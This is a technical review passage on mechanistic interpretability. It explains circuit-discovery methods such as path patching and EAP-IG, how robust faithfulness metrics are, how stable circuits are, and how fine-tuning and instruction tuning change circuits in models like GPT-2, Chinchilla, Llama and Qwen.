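All three kinds of composition occur here. The previous-token heads feed the keys of the induction heads, which feed mainly the values of the S-inhibition heads. The S-inhibition heads feed the queries of the name movers, which would otherwise attend to "John" as well.

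In the two-layer models, an induction head at the second "John" would predict "went". In this circuit, the useful part of its output is, unexpectedly, a pointer to the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how the heads produce this pointer. They also only speculate that the negative name movers may keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

### Path patching

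Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the logits. At each stage they asked which earlier heads directly affected the components they had already found, and they introduced path patching to answer this. Suppose we want to know whether head 7.9 affects where the name mover 9.9 attends. The procedure takes four runs:

1. Run the model on a prompt with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to", and save the activations.
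2. Run it on the prompt about Mary and John and save those activations too.
3. Run the Mary and John prompt again with every head frozen at its value from run 2, except 7.9, which gets its output from run 1. Recompute the MLP layers and record the query that 9.9 would now form at "to".
4. Run the Mary and John prompt once more, replace only that query with the recorded one, and recompute everything after it.

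If the logit difference drops in the last run, the path from 7.9 to the query of 9.9 matters. In run 3, freezing the other heads blocks indirect routes, such as one from 7.9 through a head in layer 8. The three-name prompt keeps the original's grammar but repeats no name, so the patch removes only the information needed to choose between the names. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) later generalised the method to any number of paths, according to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025).

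Patching each head's direct path to the logits identified the three name movers and the two negative name movers. To check that the name movers copy names, the researchers passed the vectors of name tokens through each head's OV circuit and then the unembedding. The input name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Wang and colleagues then found the S-inhibition heads by patching paths into the name movers' queries. These heads could be marking the name "John", its position, or both. To test this, they replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts. When the altered prompts had random names in the same positions, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. Swapping the first "Mary" and "John" instead lowered it to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". Position therefore matters more than the name, and it seems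 to be relative position, because adding text before the sentence made almost no difference.

If the model avoids repeated names, as the circuit suggests, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives something away, and the model then ranked "John" above "Mary" on 23% of prompts. An extra mention of "John" instead left the error rate at 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

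### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the logit difference between the two names remains. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a logit of 14 and "John" a logit of 10, while the circuit alone gives them 12 and 9. The logit difference has fallen from 4 to 3, so the circuit's faithfulness is 3/4, or 75%.

To test the real circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over three-name prompts from the same template. The average logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit recovered 87% of it. They left the MLP layers intact. When every MLP layer after the first was ablated, the difference dropped to −1.1, so the circuit's 26 heads can't do the task without those layers.

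Faithfulness alone is a weak test of a circuit. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers in the full model, they expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup name movers did their job instead. The researchers suspect that the model learned to tolerate such losses because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. A circuit without the backups could be perfectly faithful and still omit parts that the model relies on in other conditions.

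They therefore added two criteria. F(C) is the average logit difference when only the circuit C runs, and F(M) is the average logit difference of the full model.

- Completeness requires that |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small for every subset K of the circuit. The circuit and the model should react in the same way to any further damage.
- Minimality requires that every component v makes a clear difference in at least some situation. There must be a set K of other components such that removing v as well as K changes the circuit's score substantially.

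The second criterion allows for redundancy. With all four S-inhibition heads removed, the circuit's logit difference was 0.24, and restoring head 8.10 alone raised it to 1.01. In tests of this kind, every head in the circuit had an effect of at least 1% of the original difference, which is a low threshold.

The circuit did less well on completeness. It matched the model when Wang and colleagues removed random subsets or whole groups of heads from both. But a search for the worst subsets found differences as large as 3.09, or 87% of the full logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several groups, and nobody could explain them. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's score, so it was more faithful than the circuit of 26, but random removals easily showed that it was incomplete.

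### EAP-IG, a cheaper search

Path patching is slow. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges (connections between two components), and testing each one requires separate runs of the model. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, estimates all the effects at once using gradients. For an edge from u to v, the estimated effect on the logit difference is

(z′ − z) · g

where z is the output of u on the original prompt, z′ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and g is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the input of v. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for the whole model.

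The estimate fails when the effect levels off. Suppose the logit difference equals an activation z up to a maximum of 1, and z is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching would reduce the logit difference from 1 to 0. But the gradient at z = 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) fixed this with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between the two prompts. With five points, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the gradients in the example are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so the estimate is (0 − 2) × 0.4 = −0.8, close to the true change of −1. The full method, EAP-IG, blends the token embeddings of the two prompts and computes the gradients from each blend, and five steps were enough in practice.

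EAP-IG found circuits at least as faithful as those from EAP on all six tasks that Hanna and colleagues tried, but both methods did poorly on the indirect-object task. When they scored edges by logit difference, both levelled off at a faithfulness of 0.6, while circuits based on real patching quickly passed 0.8. So if EAP-IG fails to find a circuit, the reason may be that it only approximates patching.

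Hanna and colleagues also warn against judging circuits by how many components they share. Their circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task.

### Scores that depend on the ablation

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the circuit with other reasonable methods and got very different scores. Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the recovered performance substantially. Ablating at every token position, instead of only where a head is inactive in the proposed circuit, lowered it. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which defines the circuit as specific edges at specific positions, had a median score well above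 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after dividing. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Averaging the logit differences before dividing gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%, even though the circuit matches the model on neither prompt. Averaging the separate percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Something similar happens in the real circuit, where individual scores vary widely and a few reach tens of thousands of percent.

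Miller and colleagues think that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Averages over three-name prompts still contain the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Zero ablation removes that information too, so the circuit must also include the components that supply it. A score is therefore incomplete without its ablation method. This answers part of the objection, since different scores can each be correct for a different task, but it doesn't explain the large spread between prompts under a single method.

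The choice of corrupted prompt also affects the score. Hanna and colleagues rescale scores as (m − b′)/(b − b′), where m is the circuit's logit difference, b is the full model's, and b′ is the full model's on the corrupted prompt. In the earlier example, m is 3 and b is 4. If the corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Sally", b′ is about 0 and the score stays at 75%. If it replaces that "John" with "Mary", b′ is about −4 and the same m gives a score of 87.5%.

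### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even with a fixed test, more than one circuit may pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained multilayer perceptrons on Boolean functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. The result shows that the problem exists in these tiny networks, but not how common it is in language models.

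The follow-up study, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), measured how much circuits in language models change when the data change. The researchers redrew the prompts at random from the same dataset 100 times and searched for a circuit each time. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number of distinct edges in the two circuits combined. The average was 0.56 across three models and three tasks, including the indirect-object task. For two circuits of 100 edges each, that means about 72 shared edges. Circuits from paraphrased prompts were more similar, with an index of 0.80.

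Some of this variation is in the model's behaviour. With exact patching in GPT-2 small, an edge's effect varied between prompts by about half its average size. EAP added noise, and its estimates often varied by more than their average size. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, found a similar dependence on the prompt in Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google. The important edges for addition fell into about five families, depending on how many digits each number had. Sun gives each edge a continuous importance score, which avoids an arbitrary cutoff for which edges belong to the circuit.

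Méloux and colleagues also compared Llama-3.2-1B with its instruction-tuned version. The circuits they extracted from both were less stable than those from GPT-2 small, and tuning made little difference. But the tuned model's indirect-object circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Differences between circuits that match the model so poorly are weak evidence that it has several mechanisms for the task.

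The researchers distinguish instability from true ambiguity, because more data or better estimates might reduce instability. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. The index counts trivial and crucial edges equally, so it could hide a stable core. When comparing a base model with its tuned version, it helps to first measure how well two searches on the same model agree. Without that baseline, an overlap of 0.6 between the two models would look like an effect of tuning.

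Even the handling of ties can affect the results. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) found high overlap between the attention heads selected in two versions of a model trained on small proof problems. When they chose randomly among heads with equal scores, much of the overlap disappeared.

*MIB* (2025), short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, proposes a common standard for comparing methods directly. Its results support attribution methods such as EAP-IG, but give less support to using sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into features, to locate variables that researchers already know. Even with a shared benchmark, someone still has to choose the ablations and corrupted prompts. The developers plan to keep extending it.

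### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

GPT-2 small was already far behind the best models in 2022, and it wasn't clear that the same methods would work on a large model. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran an early test in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), which studied Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 64 heads per layer. Later work on large models relies more on features than on whole heads and MLP layers.

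The task was multiple-choice questions with answers labelled A to D. Chinchilla 70B chose the right letter 68% of the time, while the 7-billion-parameter version did so 26% of the time, about as good as guessing. The smaller model scored 32% when the researchers tested it on the text of the answers instead. It seems to have had some of the knowledge but not the ability to connect an answer to its letter. Lieberum and colleagues studied only how the large model makes that connection, on six topics where it did well.

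The basic methods carried over. Because the logits are a sum, the researchers could calculate each component's direct contribution without patching each one separately. They found that 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter. Patching all 45 from one question into another recovered most of the model's performance on the first question.

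The "correct letter" heads resemble name movers. At the last token, they attend to the label of the right answer and raise that letter's logit. Earlier heads supply their queries, as the S-inhibition heads do for the name movers in GPT-2 small. The most prominent earlier head, head 18 in layer 24, attends to the text of the right answer and carries information about it to the last token.

Lieberum and colleagues then tried to work out what the queries and keys represent. They could compress both to three dimensions with no loss of performance on the original questions. In this space, the keys for A, B, C and D form the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query points towards the correct one. They guessed that the space encodes "Nth item in a list", a feature that should work for any labels.

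The guess was only partly right. Changing the punctuation between answers made no significant difference. But with random capital letters as labels, the compressed heads recovered only a third to half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, the full model did poorly and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. The space therefore holds both general information about order and information specific to A, B, C and D.

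The study also left unexplained why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects when the researchers patched them, though later layers may have compensated. It did not cover how Chinchilla determines which answer is true.

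## Entity tracking in Llama-7B and its fine-tuned versions

GPT-2 small and Chinchilla are base models, so their circuits can't show what tuning does. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) found a circuit for entity tracking in a base model, then looked for it in three tuned versions of that model. Entity tracking is the ability to keep track of which properties belong to which thing in a text.

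Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes labeled with random letters, and nothing moves between them. For example, one prompt states that an apple is in Box F, a computer is in Box Q and so on, then ends with the unfinished sentence "Box F contains the". The correct next token is "apple". Guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time. The final sentence reverses the order used in the list, naming the box before the object. If both used the same order, the words "Box F contains the" would already have appeared in the prompt, and an induction head could copy what followed them.

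The base model was Llama-7B, which Meta released in 2023. Vicuna-7B is Llama-7B fine-tuned on conversations shared by users of a chatbot. Goat-7B is Llama-7B fine-tuned on computer-generated arithmetic problems using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. Prakash and colleagues trained the third fine-tuned version, FLoat-7B, on the same arithmetic problems without LoRA, updating all the weights.

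### Four groups of heads

The researchers worked backwards from the logits with path patching, as in the GPT-2 study, using 300 prompts. They scored each path by the relative change in the probability of the right answer. For example, a path that lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.45 when patched scores −0.25. They added the paths with the most negative scores to the circuit and left all the MLP layers running. For the prompt about the apple, the circuit looks like this:

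| Group | Heads before and after pruning | Active at | Attends mainly to | Feeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, structure readers | 5, 5 | "F" in the list | its own clause | values of group C |
| C, position detectors | 25, 20 | "F" in the question | "F" in the list | values of group B |
| B, position transmitters | 10, 7 | final "the" | "F" in the question | queries of group A |
| A, value fetchers | 50, 40 | final "the" | "apple" | logits |

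Groups D, C and B pass along information about where the answer is, rather than passing the word "apple" itself through the box labels. The value fetchers then attend to that position and copy the object, much as the name movers copy a name in GPT-2 small.

Path patching ranks heads but gives no natural cutoff, so the researchers chose to start with 90. They then removed redundant heads with a version of the minimality test from the GPT-2 study, dropping every head that contributed less than 1%, which left 72. A head is counted once for each position where it works, so the 72 entries are 67 different heads. Head 23 in layer 11, for instance, appears in three groups.

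### The same heads after tuning

Prakash and colleagues then ran this circuit in all four models without changing its list of heads. They measured faithfulness as the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's.

| Model | Tuning data | Full-model accuracy | Circuit accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
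| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size get almost nothing right. In the two arithmetic-tuned models, the circuit from Llama outperforms the full Llama model, so tuning has improved either these heads or the MLP layers alongside them. This improvement accounts for less than half of the gain from 0.66 to 0.82, and the rest depends on other heads.

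To find those other heads, Prakash and colleagues repeated the search in Goat and FLoat. Each search found a circuit of 175 heads in the same four groups, with faithfulness of 0.99 in Goat and 1.00 in FLoat. They describe these circuits as approximate supersets of the original. In each, 54 of the original 72 entries appear in the same group. Five of Llama's value fetchers appear among Goat's position transmitters instead, which could be a sign of rewiring, but only one of the five changed groups this way in FLoat.

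The researchers conclude that tuning added components to the circuit. The difference in size is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because they started from 200 heads in the tuned models and only 90 in Llama. When they ran only Goat's 175 heads in the untuned Llama, accuracy was 0.77, well above the 0.66 of Llama's own circuit. Many of the "added" heads could therefore already help with the task before tuning, which is evidence against their conclusion. The researchers suspect that some heads outside the circuit work against the right answer in the base model.

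Even the larger circuits are incomplete. With all 68 value fetchers ablated, the FLoat circuit's accuracy falls to 0.08, but the full FLoat model still reaches 0.51. Either the search missed many heads that do the same job, or backup heads take over.

### How the circuit carries position

The heads in groups B and C might carry the object, the box label or the position of the answer. To distinguish these, Prakash and colleagues patched activations between prompts for which each possibility predicts a different answer. Suppose that in the first prompt a document is in Box X, a pot is in Box Y and a cross is in Box Z, and the question is what Box X contains. In the second, a book is in Box A, a cup is in Box B and a computer is in Box C, and the question is what Box C contains. The experimenter runs the model on the first prompt but replaces the output of some heads with their output on the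 second.

If the heads carry the object, the model should now answer "computer". If they carry the position, it should answer "cross", the third object in the first prompt. "Cross" doesn't occur in the second prompt, and there is no Box C in the first, so neither the object nor the label could produce that answer. A similar pair of prompts tests for the label.

Because testing every subset of heads would take too long, the researchers used desiderata-based component masking, which learns by gradient descent which heads to patch. The training raises the logit of the predicted answer and penalises selecting unnecessary heads. The method selected all 40 value fetchers for the object, and 5 of the 7 transmitters and 14 of the 20 detectors for position. None of the three tests identified a function for the structure readers, and their name describes only where they attend.

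"Position" could mean a count of tokens or a count of boxes. Further tests on the transmitters added text to the second prompt. Extra words between an object and its box had little effect, and 38% of the time the model gave the answer predicted by position. An additional clause at the start lowered this to 25%, and mentioning three more boxes before the relevant clause lowered it to 20%. The researchers speculate that the model numbers the object-box pairs from the start of the text. Meaning also seems to matter, because the rate was only 18% when the relevant clause stated that the object was *not* in the box. Even the highest of these rates is low, so a simple count of boxes can't be the full explanation.

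Prakash and colleagues patched the same heads in the three fine-tuned models and found that each group had the same function as in Llama-7B. The value fetcher heads in all three models were better at retrieving the right object than those in Llama-7B.

### Patching from one model into another

The researchers introduced cross-model activation patching to find which step had improved. It uses two models and one prompt, whereas ordinary activation patching uses one model and two prompts. They ran Goat on a prompt and saved the outputs of a group of heads. They then ran Llama on the same prompt, replacing the outputs of the corresponding heads with the saved ones, and repeated the procedure with FLoat.

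Patching the value fetchers raised Llama's accuracy to the tuned models' full level, and patching the position transmitters also raised it substantially. The patches could have failed, because tuning might have changed the directions in which the heads write, and Llama's later layers would then have received noise.

The value fetchers are the last step of the circuit, so their outputs in Goat include the benefit of every improvement in earlier layers. Patching those outputs into Llama would therefore close the gap even if tuning had left the value fetchers' own weights unchanged. The transmitter result is more specific. Llama's own value fetchers do better when they receive Goat's information about position, so at least part of the improvement must lie in or before the transmitters. Copying the value fetchers' weights from Goat into Llama, rather than their outputs, would test whether those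 heads improved as well.

### Conversations and arithmetic

Vicuna is the only one of the three tuned models trained on conversations, and it barely improved. Its accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.67, a difference of five prompts out of 500, which is well within sampling error. The improvement that needs explaining therefore comes from arithmetic tuning. Instruction tuning left the circuit almost unchanged, but the prompts were plain sentences to complete, so the test would have missed changes that appear only within a chat template.

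The pattern may also be specific to these models. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) compared several model families and found nearly the opposite. Additional training on mathematics helped only marginally, if at all, while alignment tuning consistently helped base models, especially small ones. Training on code helped models of every family and size. Goat was fine-tuned on arithmetic problems, which are much narrower than general mathematical text, and this might account for part of the disagreement.

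### Stable nodes and shifting edges

The main challenge to the idea that tuning just strengthens existing circuits came from Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*. They argue that earlier studies picked tasks the base model could already do, which left little need for tuning to build new circuits. They therefore chose arithmetic tasks that base models do badly, and trained on those same tasks. Their main model was Pythia-1.4B, and they repeated the addition and subtraction analysis on GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B.

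| Task | Example | Accuracy before tuning | After tuning all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 12 + 7 = | 18.3% | 79.2% |
| Multiplication and division | 26 × 15 = | 39.8% | 95.8% |
| Number sequences | 26, 66, 106, 146, … | 15.7% | 91.5% |
| Least common multiple | LCM(200, 400) = | 18.8% | 91.4% |
| Linear functions | y = 5x + 201 for x = 1, 2, 3, 4 | 32.0% | 100% |

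At each checkpoint during tuning, the researchers used EAP-IG to search for a circuit and kept the top 5% of edges. Faithfulness was above 80% on most tasks, even before tuning. A faithful circuit in an untuned model mostly reproduces wrong answers, so they also checked that the circuits stayed similar when they altered part of the data. The circuits were far more stable than those from a randomly initialised network.

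They then counted how many nodes and edges entered or left the circuit between checkpoints, as a share of the number at the start. The rate was two to three times higher for edges than for nodes, and edges changed more in all three models, with both LoRA and full tuning. Most of the changed edges were in the middle layers, and the early layers hardly changed.

Part of that ratio arises because a node stays in the circuit as long as it keeps at least one edge. If a head has ten edges and tuning replaces six of them, that counts as twelve edge changes (six removed and six added) but no node changes. Edges near the 5% cutoff can also enter or leave the circuit by chance. Méloux and colleagues found that repeated searches in the same model select noticeably different edges.

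Two other results suggest that the changes are not all noise. The number of changes fell steadily as training went on, which chance alone wouldn't explain. And when Wang, Hu and colleagues gave larger LoRA corrections to the five layers where the most edges had changed, accuracy on number sequences reached 92.2%, compared with 81.7% when they chose five layers at random and trained the same number of weights.

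The two studies differ in their tasks and in what they measured. Llama already got two thirds of the box prompts right and was not fine-tuned on that task. The Pythia model started much lower and was trained on the task that the researchers later examined. Prakash and colleagues compared lists of heads but did not count edges, so their results don't show how much the connections changed. The studies can be compared on nodes, and both found considerable stability there.

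Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, provide some evidence on which difference matters more. They tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B through supervised fine-tuning on narrow tasks. They measured change in a circuit by summing the absolute changes in the causal effect of every edge, which avoids a cutoff. Circuits changed less for tasks that the model had already mastered, so the choice of task does matter. Yet these circuits still changed a lot, even when accuracy was 100% before tuning. This suggests that Prakash and colleagues might also have found shifting edges if they had measured them. However, the sum also grows when every edge becomes stronger, so it can't separate rewiring from reweighting.

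Attention components changed much more than MLP layers in these experiments. Chen and colleagues relate this to a rough division in which attention handles skills such as copying and MLP layers store knowledge. The box circuit consists entirely of attention heads.

### Predicting a circuit before tuning

Developers commonly use circuits to locate the components responsible for a task and then train only those, to protect the model's other abilities. If tuning changes the circuit, the components they chose may not be the ones that matter afterwards. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, tried to predict the later circuit in advance.

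Their method starts from attribution patching, the gradient-based estimate that EAP also uses. It gives each component a an importance score E(θ), which depends on the weights θ. They also calculate S(θ), the gradient of that score with respect to the weights. To learn which way tuning will move the weights, they run a tiny trial on 1% of the data at 1% of the usual learning rate, which changes the weights by Δθ. They then extrapolate K times as far in the same direction:

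E(after tuning) ≈ E(θ) + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ

Suppose a component's score is 0.1 and rises by 0.02 per trial-sized step at the start and by 0.04 per step at K = 20. The average rate is 0.03, so the predicted score is 0.1 + 20 × 0.03 = 0.7. A component that looks unimportant before tuning could therefore rank near the top. In practice, the researchers average the predictions over ten values of K. The method requires a short trial of tuning as well as the original weights, and it assumes that full tuning continues in roughly the same direction as the trial.

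The researchers tested the predictions on four tasks in Mistral-7B, including indirect objects and induction. The untuned model's circuit shared 18 to 26% of its 50 most important units with the fully tuned model's circuit, while the predicted circuit shared 28 to 36%. This is an improvement, but about two thirds of the predicted top 50 were still wrong. The test was also not fully blind, because the researchers chose the range of K for each task by comparing predictions with the tuned model.

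The predictions were more useful for deciding what to train. On arithmetic, distributing LoRA capacity by predicted importance gave 100% accuracy, compared with 83.5% using the untuned model's circuit. Using the circuit found after the small trial gave 99.6%, so extrapolation added little there, although its advantage grew on harder problems. All of these tasks have one-token answers. Chen, Zhu and Wang call this a limitation, since instruction tuning trains a model on long replies and nobody yet knows how to combine the circuits for hundreds of successive tokens into one prediction.

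## Conflicts between prompt and memory in base and instruct models

Prakash and colleagues used box prompts, which test a skill that instruction tuning doesn't train directly. Instruction tuning teaches a model to act on what the user writes, so it relates more directly to how the model responds when the prompt contradicts its memory. For example, if a prompt states that the capital of Russia is Tokyo, the model can answer from the prompt or from its weights. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compares how the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B handle such conflicts.

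The experiments used 764 facts for Llama and Qwen and 870 for Gemma, all with one-token answers. Most of the facts pair an athlete with a sport. Each prompt contains a falsehood in one of two forms. The short form gives it in one sentence, such as "The name of the capital city of Russia is Tokyo", then repeats the sentence without its last word. The long form is a passage that adds invented evidence, such as a royal palace in Tokyo, and ends with a question and the start of an answer.

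### How often the models follow the prompt

The table shows the share of prompts on which each model gave the false answer.

| Model | One sentence, base | One sentence, instruct | Passage, base | Passage, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.675 | 0.263 | 0.983 | 0.954 |
| Qwen | 0.645 | 0.220 | 1.000 | 0.878 |
| Gemma | 0.870 | 0.369 | 0.997 | 0.992 |

When the prompt states a falsehood in one sentence, the instruct models follow it far less often than the base models. When the prompt contains a passage, both follow it nearly always, although Qwen's rate still drops by 12 points after tuning. When tuning stops a model from following the prompt, the model usually gives the answer from memory instead. Gemma gives the false answer on about 436 fewer prompts after tuning, and only 48 of its replies contain neither the false answer nor the remembered one.

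Pandere and colleagues interpret the drop as reasonable scepticism towards an unsupported claim. But every claim in the prompts was false, so the models may rely less on any short statement that contradicts their memory. Testing prompts that state a true fact from after training would help distinguish these explanations. The researchers accept that the same tendency could make a model reject a correct but brief update.

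Copying is another possible explanation. The short prompts repeat a sentence word for word, so an induction head could supply "Tokyo" without any judgment about sources. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) reports that instruction tuning makes the processing of repeated text less automatic and more controlled, and this change may explain some of the drop.

The long prompts also differ from the short ones in that they repeat the false answer three to five times and end in a question-and-answer format. Testing the effect of evidence alone would require a prompt with the same repetition and format but no evidence for the false answer.

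### Context heads and memory heads

A context head is an attention head that raises the logit of the answer in the prompt, and a memory head is one that raises the logit of the answer stored in the weights. The terms come from *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024), which traced the model's choice between the two answers to a small set of heads in late layers and found that removing some of them changed which source the model relied on.

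Many influential heads do both jobs. Pandere and colleagues call this superposition, though here the word only means that one head has two functions. They give each head an index

S = (c − m) / (|c| + |m|)

where c is the head's pull towards the prompt's answer and m its pull towards the remembered one. A pure context head scores +1 and a pure memory head −1. A head with c = 3 and m = 1 scores 0.5. If tuning halved both pulls, the head would still score 0.5, so the index describes a head's role but not its strength.

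To find the important heads, the researchers used gradients to estimate how much a small change in each head's output would shift the logit difference between the two answers. They scored edges with EAP-IG and checked the top heads with path patching.

### Gating or rewiring

Gating means that the same heads matter after tuning but with different weights. Rewiring means that a largely new set of heads takes over. Pandere and colleagues chose between them with a decision table:

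| Head overlap | Edge overlap | Change in behaviour | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Small | No change |
| High | High | Large | Strict gating |
| High | Low | Large | Gating with rewired edges |
| Low | Low | Large | Rewiring |

They decided in advance that an overlap above 0.6 would count as high and one below 0.3 as low. The table has no row for values in between. Its definition of "rewiring" is also unusual. If tuning kept all the heads but connected them differently, most people would call that rewiring, but in the table it would count as a kind of gating. Evidence about edges therefore can't change a classification of gating.

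The Jaccard index measures overlap, here for both heads and edges. Suppose the ten most important heads in the base model and the ten in the instruct model share eight. Each list has two heads that the other lacks, so there are 8 + 2 + 2 = 12 distinct heads and the index is 8/12, or 0.67. Nine shared heads give 9/11, or 0.82, and seven give 7/13, or 0.54. Two lists of ten must therefore share at least eight heads to reach the threshold of 0.6.

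| Heads compared | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10, one sentence | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Top 20, one sentence | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Top 10, passage | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Top 20, passage | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Top 10 context heads | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Top 10 memory heads | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.82 |

These overlaps are far above chance, since two random lists of ten heads would rarely share more than one. Most of the heads also kept their roles, and only two or three per model family switched between context and memory.

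Edges overlapped less than nodes. Of the top 50 edges, the base and instruct versions shared 38 in Llama, 35 in Gemma and 28 in Qwen, giving Jaccard indices of 0.61, 0.54 and 0.39. This agrees with the earlier finding by Wang, Hu and colleagues that tuning changes edges more than nodes. The researchers classified Llama as strict gating, and Qwen and Gemma as gating with an ambiguous change in the edges.

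### Ablating the heads

Overlap alone doesn't show that these heads cause the behaviour, so Pandere and colleagues replaced the outputs of the top five context heads with their averages and measured how often the model still followed the one-sentence prompts. They did the same with the top five memory heads. As a control, they ablated ten random sets of five other heads from the upper half of the network.

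| Model | Rate before ablation | Change, context heads | Average change, random control for context heads | Change, memory heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | 0.675 | −0.31 | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| Llama instruct | 0.263 | −0.10 | −0.01 | +0.04 |
| Qwen base | 0.645 | −0.41 | −0.03 | +0.20 |
| Qwen instruct | 0.220 | −0.12 | +0.02 | +0.15 |
| Gemma base | 0.870 | −0.83 | 0.00 | +0.10 |
| Gemma instruct | 0.369 | −0.34 | 0.00 | +0.25 |

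In all six models, ablating the context heads had a larger effect than ablating any of the ten random sets of heads. The same was true of the memory heads in Qwen and Gemma but not in Llama, where their effects were small.

Context heads account for a similar share of prompt-following before and after instruction tuning. Ablating them removed 95% of prompt-following in base Gemma and 92% in its instruct version, compared with 64% and 55% for Qwen, and 46% and 38% for Llama. The absolute drops are much smaller in the instruct models, which followed the prompt less often to begin with. The similarity in shares is probably the study's best evidence for gating.

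The researchers also amplified the heads and tried zero ablation. All 36 combinations of model and intervention changed behaviour in the predicted direction. They put the probability of this happening by chance at 2⁻³⁶, but that assumes the results are independent. Zero ablation and mean ablation of the same five heads are nearly the same experiment, so the evidence is weaker than this number implies, though still good.

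### How secure the verdict is

Qwen barely meets the 0.6 threshold for head overlap. Its final verdict uses the average of the overlaps for context heads (0.67) and memory heads (0.54), which is 0.603 when calculated from the unrounded values. One fewer shared head in either list would have put Qwen in the middle band, for which the decision table has no verdict. Its top-20 overlap on the short prompts is already in that band. However, all the head overlaps are well above the 0.3 that would indicate rewiring.

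The edge results depend on how many edges we compare:

| Edges compared | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Top 20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Top 50 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Top 100 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Top 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

All three model families would count as strict gating with the top 10 edges, but none would with the top 1,000. Pandere and colleagues write that using 1,000 edges would make all three overlaps low, although all three are above the paper's own limit of 0.3. The label "strict gating" for Llama therefore depends on the cutoff, whereas the claim that no family reached the rewired band holds at every cutoff they report.

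The researchers compared their overlaps with random lists, an easy test to pass, and not with repeated searches in the same model. Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.56 between such searches, though in other models and tasks. An overlap of 0.54 or 0.61 between a base model and its instruct version may therefore reflect little real change in the edges. Qwen's overlap of 0.39 looks more like a real difference.

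The prompts were plain text with no chat template, so the researchers could give both versions the same tokens, but people normally use instruct models through a template. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared Gemma-2-9B with its instruct version and found similar activations at corresponding depths on web text. On prompts that contained instructions, activations in the later layers were much less similar. The conflict prompts look more like web text than instructions, and the conflict heads are in the later layers, so the study may have tested these heads on the kind of text where tuning changes them least.

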